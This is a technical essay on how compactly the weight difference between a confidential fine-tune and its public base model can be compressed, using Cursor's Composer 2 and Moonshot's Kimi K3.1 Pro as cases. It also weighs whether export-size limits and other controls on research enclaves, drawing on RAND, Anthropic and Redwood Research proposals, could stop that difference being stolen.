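A compressor can't close this gap by encoding the weights better, because the short description specifies the training run. Whoever ran the training has the questions, the rewards and the seeds. Someone with only the base and the fine-tune would have to infer the training data from billions of small weight changes. Attackers can extract some of a model's training text, but far less than they would need to reconstruct the entire run in the right order.

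Training a small adapter avoids the problem only because it produces a different fine-tune. The sizes demonstrated so far for a faithful copy made from the weights alone are those achieved by delta compression.

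## When the delta is everything that is secret

The proprietary part of a fine-tune is whatever in its weights nobody can obtain from the public base. This is the same as the delta if the base is public, outsiders can identify it, and the two models' parameters correspond one to one. Whether stealing the delta amounts to stealing the product depends on how much of the product's value is in the weights. Two commercial models from 2026 meet most of these conditions.

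### Composer 2

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a public model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, according to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the traffic between Cursor's editor and its servers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. Moonshot confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and Cursor's research team then named the base in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

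The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base had. For Composer 2.5, which started from the same K2.5 checkpoint, Cursor puts its own share at 85 per cent, or almost six times the base's compute.

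These figures show that Cursor put considerable effort into training, but they don't determine the size of the delta, because compute doesn't convert into bits at a fixed rate. RL supplies far less information per token than continued pretraining, so the delta's size depends heavily on how Cursor split its compute between the two.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes both stages. Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, and finished that stage with a short round of SFT. It then applied RL to all the parameters. If the whole of Cursor's compute had gone into continued pretraining at the same cost per token, it would have covered at least 45 trillion tokens, three times the 15 trillion or so that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives for the last pretraining stage of K2.5. That is an implausible amount for a collection dominated by code,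 so RL probably took a large share. (The estimate depends on what Robinson counted as the base's compute.)

Even a modest amount of continued pretraining could matter. At about 1 bit per token, a trillion tokens would supply roughly one bit for each of K2.5's 1.04 trillion parameters. Someone also couldn't leave those changes out and keep only the ones from RL. Cursor tested its recipe on a smaller Qwen model, with three amounts of continued pretraining followed by identical RL runs. The versions that predicted code better after continued pretraining earned higher rewards after RL.

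According to the technical report, Cursor sent updated weights during RL to the processors that generated answers, and the difference between one upload and the next compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". Five gigabytes would be 0.04 bits per parameter. Like PULSE's patches, this difference covers a single training step, and it starts from a checkpoint that only Cursor and its partners have, so it doesn't measure how much the finished model differs from its public base.

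### How much a public base saves

Only someone with Composer 2's weights could measure its delta, but we can estimate what a public base is worth for a delta of a given size. Suppose that the weights and the delta both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_\Delta$, and that the copy may contain the same absolute error in either case. A grid with half the range needs half as many points for the same spacing, which saves one bit per number. In general,

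$$\text{bits saved per parameter} \approx \log_2 \frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

The last column of this table assumes that the full model would need 4 bits per parameter without a base.

| Public model subtracted | Size of delta relative to weights | Bits saved | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of a heavily trained reasoning model | 12% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Checkpoint before a long stretch of pretraining | 38% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
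| Unrelated model with weights of the same size | 141% | −0.5 | 4.5 |

Shiromani measured the first two sizes, for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of R1 and for a late stretch of Olmo-3's pretraining. The formula is only a rough guide, because some errors harm a model more than others of the same size. It also fails for small deltas, where it gives a negative file size.

If Composer 2 resembles the Olmo case, using the public base shrinks the file by about a third. The file already uses few bits per parameter, because Cursor runs the forward pass of the model's expert layers in a 4-bit format during training, to match how it serves the model. K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and these hold nearly all of its parameters. The format also stores one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which brings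 the total to about 4.5 bits per parameter. A delta that took more than that would be larger than the model itself.

The last row of the table covers frontier models whose bases were never public. Two separately pretrained models have unrelated weights, so subtracting them adds their variances, and the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as either model. Storing it takes half a bit more per parameter than storing the model. In practice, the subtraction usually isn't possible because the matrices have different shapes. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the bases of their flagship models. Cursor, which built earlier Composer models on an open-source base, is training its next model from scratch, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*.

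However, a thief can also use a private base if they already have a copy. Cursor says it applies RL to Composer in live use and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. Someone who had already obtained one checkpoint would need only the small difference between it and the next. Similarly, once one version of a frontier model trained from scratch leaks, its close successors are no better protected than fine-tunes of a public base.

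### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot itself provides a cleaner case, with no known continued pretraining. It had already released the weights of Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, with much more RL across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot promised in the post to release the new weights by 4 November, and it did so, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

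For those twelve days, K3.1 Pro was a confidential fine-tune of a public base that Moonshot had identified, and the difference between the two was valuable. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports independent tests by Artificial Analysis. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, the score rose from 13 per cent for K3 to 67 per cent for K3.1 Pro. On a test of automated office work, it rose from 58 to 73 per cent. Scores rose much less on tests of knowledge and reasoning, from 47 to 52 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and from 23 to 25 per cent on a physics test.

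This pattern is typical of RL, which also tends to leave a sparse delta, though we can't tell from the scores whether it left one here. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone with enough storage can now count the weights that changed. I expect this count to be the most useful single measurement for this question, but nobody seems to have published it yet.

Moonshot may still have one confidential variant. It removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and Metro Libre reports that the released model solves 81 per cent of the problems on an internal security test, compared with 90.5 per cent for the unrestricted version. If Moonshot kept the unrestricted weights, the closest public model is now K3.1 Pro instead of K3, and it probably shares most of their training. Releasing K3.1 Pro may therefore have shrunk the proprietary part of the unrestricted model.

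### Telling which base a model came from

Cursor's silence about K2.5 didn't protect much, because it could hide Composer 2's base only from people who couldn't see the weights. Even without the telltale name, someone with access to them could have subtracted the weights of each public model with the same matrix shapes and looked for a small difference.

Researchers have turned this comparison into practical tools, mainly to settle disputes about who built what. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage. Their tool reads 100 to 300 MB of sampled weights, instead of the full 15 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model, and compares the sample with a database of known bases. It then gives a verdict with a probability, though it can also abstain.

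*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares how the matrices inside each layer fit together. On small test networks and GPT-2 models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even when the descendant had been pruned or quantized. The method also correctly classified ten public Llama 2 checkpoints, three as related and seven as unrelated. It does not classify models as related just because one was distilled from the other. A model that learned to imitate Composer 2's answers but started from another base would behave like Composer 2 without having similar weights, so subtracting one from the other would save no bits.

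*Who Built This Model?* (2026) goes further by trying to distinguish models of independent origin, models from the same series and models that share a base. It does this using the singular values and singular vectors of the weight matrices. A shared series can mislead anyone estimating a delta, because two models from one series may have been pretrained separately.

Tests based on behaviour are less reliable. *TokenPrint* (2026) gives a model 250 fixed prompts, records the tokens ranked most likely near the end of its computation, and measures how much two models' lists overlap. Among the five R1 distillations it tested, the true base ranked first for one and second for the other four, an average rank of 1.8. Two models pretrained separately on identical data also overlapped more (0.48) than fine-tunes of a shared base (0.39), though correcting for vocabulary differences reduced the gap to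 0.02. An outsider could use such a test to draw up a shortlist of bases, which someone with the weights could then check by subtraction.

### Parameters without a counterpart

We can subtract a base weight from a fine-tuned weight only if both models have a weight in that position. Developers sometimes change a model's structure, which can leave some weights without a counterpart, but this usually affects only a small part of the model.

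A larger vocabulary adds rows to the token tables. A thousand new tokens in Llama-3.1-8B would add 8.2 million numbers, or 16 megabytes at 16 bits each, and every other weight would still have a counterpart in the base. If the developer replaced the whole vocabulary, the file would have to include both tables, but the matrices inside the layers would still have counterparts.

Removed layers add almost nothing to the delta, since the file only has to list which ones are missing. New layers take up their full size, unless the developer made them by copying existing layers, in which case the file only has to store how they differ from the originals. Cursor trained some of Composer 2's layers from scratch to predict several tokens ahead, which speeds up generation because the main model can check the predictions together. A copy without these layers would be slower but just as capable. Cursor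 also trained them to predict the main model's own outputs, so anyone with the main model could train replacements.

K3.1 Pro may have undergone a larger change. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, Moonshot replaced some of K3's full-attention layers with a cheaper kind that looks at only part of the text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, of which 24 have an attention type that the description could refer to. Suppose that all 24 changed, and that each contained four matrices of 7,168 by 12,288 numbers (96 attention heads with a typical size of 128). Together they would have

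$$24 \times 4 \times 7{,}168 \times 12{,}288 \approx 8.5 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, or 0.3 per cent of the model's 2.8 trillion. Storing them in full at 16 bits would add about 0.05 bits per parameter to the delta.

The correspondence can also fail because of the order of the parameters. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, and reordering them leaves its output unchanged as long as all the matrices are reordered to match. After a thorough shuffle, a fine-tune minus its base looks like the difference between two unrelated models. Several of the weight comparisons that Thakur and Khoury tested became less reliable or failed after changes of this sort, though their own score did not change. But shuffling would give a model's owner little protection, because a fine-tuned neuron still resembles its original closely enough for someone with the base to match the two. Recording the order of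 the 14,336 neurons in a Llama-3.1-8B layer takes $\log_2(14{,}336!)$ bits, about 22 kilobytes, or 0.7 megabytes for all 32 layers.

Merging, finally, combines several fine-tunes of one base by averaging their weights:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \lambda_1 W_1 + \lambda_2 W_2 + \dots + \lambda_k W_k$$

Merging models can make the proprietary part tiny, even though no single parent accounts for the result. If all the parents are public, the only secret is the list of shares $\lambda$, at most a few numbers per matrix. Bin Adil and Aamir recover such shares from sampled weights, which works because the sample of a merged model is the same weighted average of its parents' samples. They describe the mainstream merging methods as linear or nearly linear, and a nearly linear merge leaves a remainder to store. If one parent is private, the file must also contain that parent's delta.

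### What the weights leave out

A delta does not contain the system prompt (the instructions that precede each conversation), the tools the model can call, its training data, or the reward models that scored its answers. How much this matters depends on the product. Composer 2, for example, works inside software that lets it edit files, run commands, and search the web and a customer's code. Someone with only the weights would have to build a substitute for that software.

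Cursor's own results suggest how much that software contributes. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs in real projects, K2.5 scores 65.1 in Cursor's software and 73.0 according to Moonshot. Composer 2 scores 73.7, so its training added either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on the base score used. The two base scores differ by 7.9 points, so the setup alone can matter almost as much as the training. On CursorBench, which uses tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers, Composer 2 scores 61.3 and K2.5 scores 36.0, both in Cursor's software. A gain of that size must come mostly from the weights. But Cursor trained the model for this kind of work, so the weights might be less useful to a thief who wanted them for something else.

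Some abilities need both the fine-tuned weights and the software around them. Cursor trained Composer 2 to summarise its progress when a long task fills the context window, and to continue from the summary. The skill is in the weights, but the software has to prompt the model for the summary and then start it again.

Keeping the training data and rewards secret protects future versions of the model more than the current one. With the delta and the public base, a thief could run the model and even train it further, but could not repeat Cursor's training. That training rewarded coding style, communication and sensible use of tools, in environments that imitate real sessions in the editor. Cursor also uses its customers' reactions as a reward for the checkpoints it releases several times a day. A stolen copy would keep working as well as it did on the day of the theft, but it would miss later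 improvements.

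## What size limits on exports can stop

A researcher who works with a confidential fine-tune in an enclave eventually wants to take something out, such as a table of scores, a log or a trained adapter. We can state the worry about these exports as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The proprietary part of the model is its delta from a public base.
2. The delta fits in N bits.
3. The exports that the operator permits add up to more than N bits.
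4. Therefore, permitted exports could carry the proprietary part.

The first premise holds only if outsiders can identify and obtain the base, and if its parameters match those of the fine-tune. In the second, N is usually 1 to 2 bits per parameter for a good copy, though lightly trained fine-tunes need less. Once the model exists, its operator can't do much about either premise, but it can control the third because it decides what data can leave.

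The conclusion is only that the files are large enough to hold the delta. For a theft to succeed, whoever produces the files must also be able to read the weights, and the operator must fail to notice.

Limiting all exports together to fewer than N bits can also keep the delta from leaving through them. To guarantee this, N must be the smallest size at which any method could ever make a good copy, which nobody can compute. A size at which somebody has already made a good copy is enough only to warn that exports that large could carry the delta. A limit just below the best published size would stop every method published so far, but a better compression method could make it too loose.

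### Counting what leaves

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain the principle behind export limits in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. This holds even if the operator doesn't know how an intruder got in or which programs the intruder controls.

Size limits on exports suit model weights because the weights are so large. 10 GB is 0.5% of a 1-trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter. But 10 GB can also hold ten fine-tuning deltas for an 8-billion-parameter model at 1 bit per parameter.

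RAND (2024) suggested actual limits in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes five levels of security. The third level is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. One option at this level lets approved researchers run any code they like on the weights, as long as the total output stays below, for example, 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. RAND's example is a server that releases at most 400 kB an hour, or 3.5 GB a year. (RAND equates this with about 100 bits per second, but it is about 100 bytes.)

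The fourth level is meant to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Hardware enforces the limit here, for instance through cables that can't carry more data. RAND's example is 5 per cent a year. This is higher than the third level's limit, but it covers every connection to the outside, while the third level's covers only some of the ways to reach the weights. RAND says choosing these numbers well will take more research.

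Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4. Its systems can block outgoing traffic when the volume looks unusual. Anthropic expects to lower the permitted rates over time until an intruder would struggle to remove the weights before being detected. In its full report on these controls, Anthropic calls the limits experimental and a step towards networks with no outside connection, in case those become necessary. It also says that setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

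A limit set as a share of the model's size can be converted to bits per parameter. If the model is stored at 16 bits per parameter, a limit of 1 per cent a year allows 0.16 bits per parameter a year, however large the model is. The table shows how long it would take to export each kind of copy using the whole limit.

| What leaves | Bits per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | Time at 1% a year | Time at 5% a year |
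|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 16 | 16 GB | 2 TB | 100 years | 20 years |
| Full model, quantized | 4 | 4 GB | 500 GB | 25 years | 5 years |
| Delta | 2 | 2 GB | 250 GB | 12.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Delta | 1 | 1 GB | 125 GB | 6.3 years | 15 months |
| Delta | 0.31 | 0.31 GB | 39 GB | 23 months | 5 months |

The last row is the least certain. The figure of 0.31 bits comes from fine-tunes with 13 billion parameters and excludes the token tables. Nobody seems to have tested it on a model with a trillion parameters.

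RAND recommends calculating the limit from an effective size at least ten times smaller than the model's size in memory, because a 4-bit copy works fairly well and a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous by itself. For a 16-bit model, the effective size is 1.6 bits per parameter, which happens to be about the size of a compressed delta. Using this smaller size makes every time in the table ten times longer, so a one-bit delta would take 62 years to leave at 1 per cent a year. RAND's advice therefore protects a fine-tune fairly well, even though RAND was not writing about public bases.

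RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts, because some frontier models take up 1 TB or more. This limit is poorly suited to fine-tunes. The one-bit delta for an 8-billion-parameter fine-tune is 1 GB, so one researcher could export it within a month's quota. For a trillion-parameter fine-tune, the delta is 125 GB, which 50 researchers using their full quotas could export in two and a half months.

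RAND warns that export limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that they may also work poorly if weights are easy to compress. A public base causes both problems, because a thief needs to export only the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base, which is smaller than the full model and compresses better.

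### What researchers ask to take out

I calculated the sizes in the next table using 2 bytes for each stored number. The smaller model has the layout of Llama-3.1-8B. For the larger one, I assume 60 layers, each 7,168 numbers wide with 384 experts, which gives about 1 trillion parameters. The last column compares each export with a one-bit delta, which takes 1 GB for the smaller model and 125 GB for the larger.

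| Export | 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | Larger than the one-bit delta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on 100 tests | 2 kB | 2 kB | No |
| Graded answers to 10,000 questions | 2 MB | 2 MB | No |
| Rank-16 adapter on the large matrices | 84 MB | 20 GB | No |
| Logs of 10,000 tasks, 10,000 tokens each | 400 MB | 400 MB | No |
| Sparse autoencoder for one layer | 1.1 GB | 1.9 GB | Only for the smaller model |
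| Activations of one layer, 1 million tokens | 8.2 GB | 14 GB | Only for the smaller model |
| Activations of all layers, 1 million tokens | 262 GB | 860 GB | Yes |
| Full gradient | 16 GB | 2 TB | Yes |

Evaluation results are tiny. A researcher could export the scores on 100 tests half a million times before the total reached 1 GB. For this kind of work, the third premise is false and the delta is large compared with the exports.

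At 4 bytes per token, the 10,000 logs in the table take up 400 MB, more than a delta of 0.31 bits per parameter for the smaller model, but they compress well. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat transcripts with a 7-billion-parameter language model and adapters trained on similar conversations. If the model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, their result corresponds to about 1.4 bits per token, which would shrink the logs to about 17 MB. They point out that defenders can set lower limits because text compresses better than weights usually do.

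Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on for each token, to find out how the model works. In Llama-3.1-8B, one token produces 4,096 activations per layer, or 8 kB. Exporting them for all 32 layers takes 262 kB per token, so 1 GB holds the activations for about 3,800 tokens, which is fewer than 3,000 words of text. The third premise therefore becomes true after very little interpretability research.

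A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a layer's activations into features that people can try to interpret. For a single layer of the smaller model, one with 65,536 features is slightly larger than the one-bit delta.

A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model at the same precision. A size limit that allows someone to export a full gradient therefore cannot stop them from exporting a compressed delta, or even an uncompressed copy of the model.

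Adapters are a borderline case for size limits. One rank-16 adapter for the smaller model is less than a tenth the size of the one-bit delta, but twelve of them would be about the same size as the delta. For the larger model, an adapter's size depends mostly on whether it covers the experts. It would take about 20 GB if it does, and about 0.1 GB if it covers only the attention matrices.

Whether the delta is small relative to an export depends on the type of export and the size of the model. At 8 billion parameters, a handful of routine interpretability exports would exceed the delta. At a trillion, only gradients, very large collections of activations, or exports accumulated over many projects would. The total exported matters more than the size of any single file, because a per-file limit does not cap the total.

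A company that sells access to its model has to send the model's answers out to customers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, first posted in 2024, estimates that a company's best model might generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters, give or take a factor of ten or more. This assumes that companies spend roughly as much on running that model as on training it. Most of the text a model processes is input, which doesn't have to be sent out.

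If a model generates one token per parameter and each token compresses to 1.4 bits, its answers take up 1.4 bits per parameter. That is about an eleventh of the full model's size at 16 bits per parameter, but more than the size of a one-bit delta. A limit that leaves room for all the answers could therefore stop someone from taking the full model, but not the delta. Smaller models usually generate far more tokens per parameter, so such a limit would protect them less. Redwood Research hopes for stronger compression, perhaps to 0.1 bits per token, which would make the answers much smaller than the one-bit delta. It also expects that an attacker could use only a small part of the outgoing traffic, because most of it has to be real answers and users would notice if they got worse.

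### Research without access to the weights

One objection is that export size doesn't matter if the researcher never has access to the raw weights. RAND recommends a second kind of interface that withholds the weights and offers only a few reviewed functions. To evaluate a model, a researcher sends text and gets text back. To fine-tune one, a trusted researcher can send data through the model and get back gradients for the inputs. The evaluators in Google's trial with a Gemini model also never saw the weights.

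This is a good reply for evaluations, where the researcher needs only answers, but it doesn't cover all research. RAND notes that much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability gives users full access to the weights. It also warns that preventing direct copies isn't enough, because some functions that look harmless would let a user work out the weights over many calls. Someone has to review every function for this risk, and the review gets harder as the interface becomes more flexible.

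The objection also depends on the interface working as intended. Export limits are valuable mainly when the interface fails, because they hold even if an intruder has taken over the server behind it. It therefore makes sense to use both defences, and RAND calls for independent layers of this kind from its third security level up.

Companies may also have planned for a different kind of attacker. The standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 aimed to stop what it called basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, but not sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it. An outside researcher who runs their own code in an enclave has much the same opportunities as a sophisticated insider, so a company that admits such researchers has to ask whether its controls were strong enough for its own staff in the same position.

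### Copying a model through its answers

A second objection is that outsiders can copy a model without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. If distillation works well enough, protecting the delta achieves little.

A size limit on exports protects a model less if it is already on sale, because anyone who can buy enough of its answers can fine-tune the same public base on them. The result may come close to the original, at least on the tasks that the answers cover. But this distillation takes computing and time, while a stolen delta works as soon as the thief adds it to the base. An enclave may also contain a model that isn't on sale, or a version without the usual safeguards, whose answers outsiders can't buy.

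Export limits are a weak defence against distillation. At 1.4 bits per token, 1 GB holds nearly 6 billion tokens, and the 14 million maths solutions in the public dataset OpenMathInstruct-2 would take about 525 MB. A limit just below the size of the one-bit delta would stop the delta but leave room for a training set as large as OpenMathInstruct-2. To counter distillation, RAND recommends limiting how fast each user can get answers and blocking sets of queries that look like an attempt to copy the model.

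In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Haiku, a small model, ask the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, so Opus's answers took only ten bits. Haiku then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems it had failed before but Opus could solve on the easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. This, the paper's main result, might make outputs seem even more dangerous.

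However, most of the improvement didn't come from Opus. On five of the eight tests, Haiku did about as well or better when it answered its own questions, and Opus's answers added at most 1.5 percentage points. Opus had also seen the correct solution to each problem before answering. The ten bits help Haiku with only one problem and teach it nothing it could use on the next, so ten bits per problem doesn't measure how many bits a copy of Opus would need.

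The experiment is more useful for making limits stricter. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a very capable model could stay behind a tight limit and send out only yes-or-no answers, while a less capable model outside writes the full responses. Customers would get somewhat worse responses, and nobody has shown that this works for open-ended requests.

### Research that a tight limit would stop

The third objection is that any limit low enough to protect the delta would also prevent useful research. Security experts disagree about this even for full models. Some whom RAND interviewed called output limits an extremely useful tool that needn't interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to such work.

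The sizes above suggest that both sides can be right, depending on the research. Suppose an operator limits all exports from an 8-billion-parameter fine-tune to 100 MB, a tenth of the one-bit delta. Test scores, graded answers and compressed logs would fit easily. One rank-16 adapter would use most of the limit, and activations from a single layer would exceed it after about 12,000 tokens. For a trillion-parameter model, a tenth of the one-bit delta is 12.5 GB, which is enough for almost any evaluation and much interpretability research, but not for a gradient.

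Some exports that exceed the size limit don't need to leave the enclave. A researcher who requests 262 GB of activations usually wants to train a sparse autoencoder on them or find out which ones respond to a certain topic. They can do this inside the enclave if it has the right software and enough processors. Redwood Research proposes a separate area next to the data centre where approved researchers can receive large amounts of data but send out very little. Thiergart and colleagues similarly recommend moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so their traffic never crosses its boundary.

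The restrictions would hurt most when several teams want to compare results across models, or when other researchers need the raw data to check a published claim. Those researchers would have to visit the enclave, whose operator would decide who gets in and may have an interest in the result.

### Choices for the operator

Of the several ways an enclave operator can respond, the easiest is to base the export limit on the size of the delta instead of the full model. If the compressed delta isn't much larger than the files that have to leave the enclave, the operator needs other controls, as Thiergart and colleagues note for models in general.

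The operator has both sets of weights, so they can measure the delta directly:

1. Subtract the closest public model from the fine-tune, and count how many weights changed.
2. Compress the delta with several published methods, at 2 bits per parameter and below.
3. Test each compressed version on the abilities that make the fine-tune valuable, and calculate retention.
4. Take the smallest file that retains a worthwhile share of the gain, and set the limit well below its size.

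This takes little compute. One of the better methods compresses a 7-billion-parameter model in about an hour on one processor, though testing the results will take longer. RAND's factor of ten seems a reasonable starting margin for the last step, because the best published sizes fell from 2 bits per parameter to well under 1 within about two years.

The limit should apply to all users together, for as long as the weights are confidential. An allowance that resets each year would eventually let the total exceed the size of any delta. The operator also has to repeat the measurement when somebody releases a closer public model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

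Researchers lose less than it might seem by keeping adapters inside the enclave. An adapter trained on the confidential model is meant for that model, so it has limited use outside. The researcher can test it in the enclave and publish the scores. Other groups can't examine the adapter, but they couldn't have repeated the tests without the confidential weights anyway.

If the secret is only an adapter, it may take 84 MB at rank 16, or far less if its owner trained only a few parameters. A limit low enough to protect a file of a few kilobytes would block almost every export, even a page of text. A later RAND report describes the same problem with algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a company's training methods, which can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Size limits can't protect ideas or very small adapters, so owners have to rely on controlling who can see them.

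The next option is to release only aggregate results, such as the average score on a test instead of the individual answers. Thiergart and colleagues recommend aggregating inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from responses before they leave. This brings most evaluations down to a few kilobytes. But readers then have to trust the average, because they can't see whether the grader marked correct answers as wrong, or whether a compressed log of one strange failure would have been more informative than the score. This is a serious loss for safety evaluations, where a single failure can be the most important finding. An operator could reduce it by releasing a few selected transcripts along with the averages.

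Hospitals and health services face a related problem with patient records. In a trusted research environment, approved researchers analyse the records on the host's computers, and trained staff check each table or graph before it leaves. They look for results that could identify a patient, such as a count of two people with a rare disease in one town. They can also ask why the researcher needs an output, and request a smaller one if the reason is weak.

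Human checking suits the small exports in the table. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about 11 hours for 1 MB of plain text, so the 2 MB of graded answers would take about three working days. The 400 MB of logs would take more than two years of full-time work. Nobody can judge by eye whether millions of activations are what the researcher says they are. For model research, checkers would mostly have to enforce a size limit and a stated purpose, and keep inside the enclave any file that is too large to read. The enclave would have to pay the checkers, and researchers would have to wait for their exports to be checked.

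The strictest option is to disconnect the enclave from all outside networks. RAND's third option for researchers is a room where they can do anything with the weights on computers that have no external connections, while guards make sure that no storage devices enter or leave. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to extend to many people, and would limit access to 50 people. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a similar degree of isolation for running models, with hardware that lets data through in only one direction. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them impractical for most other purposes. Fixed software would be especially difficult for a research group that changes its code every day.
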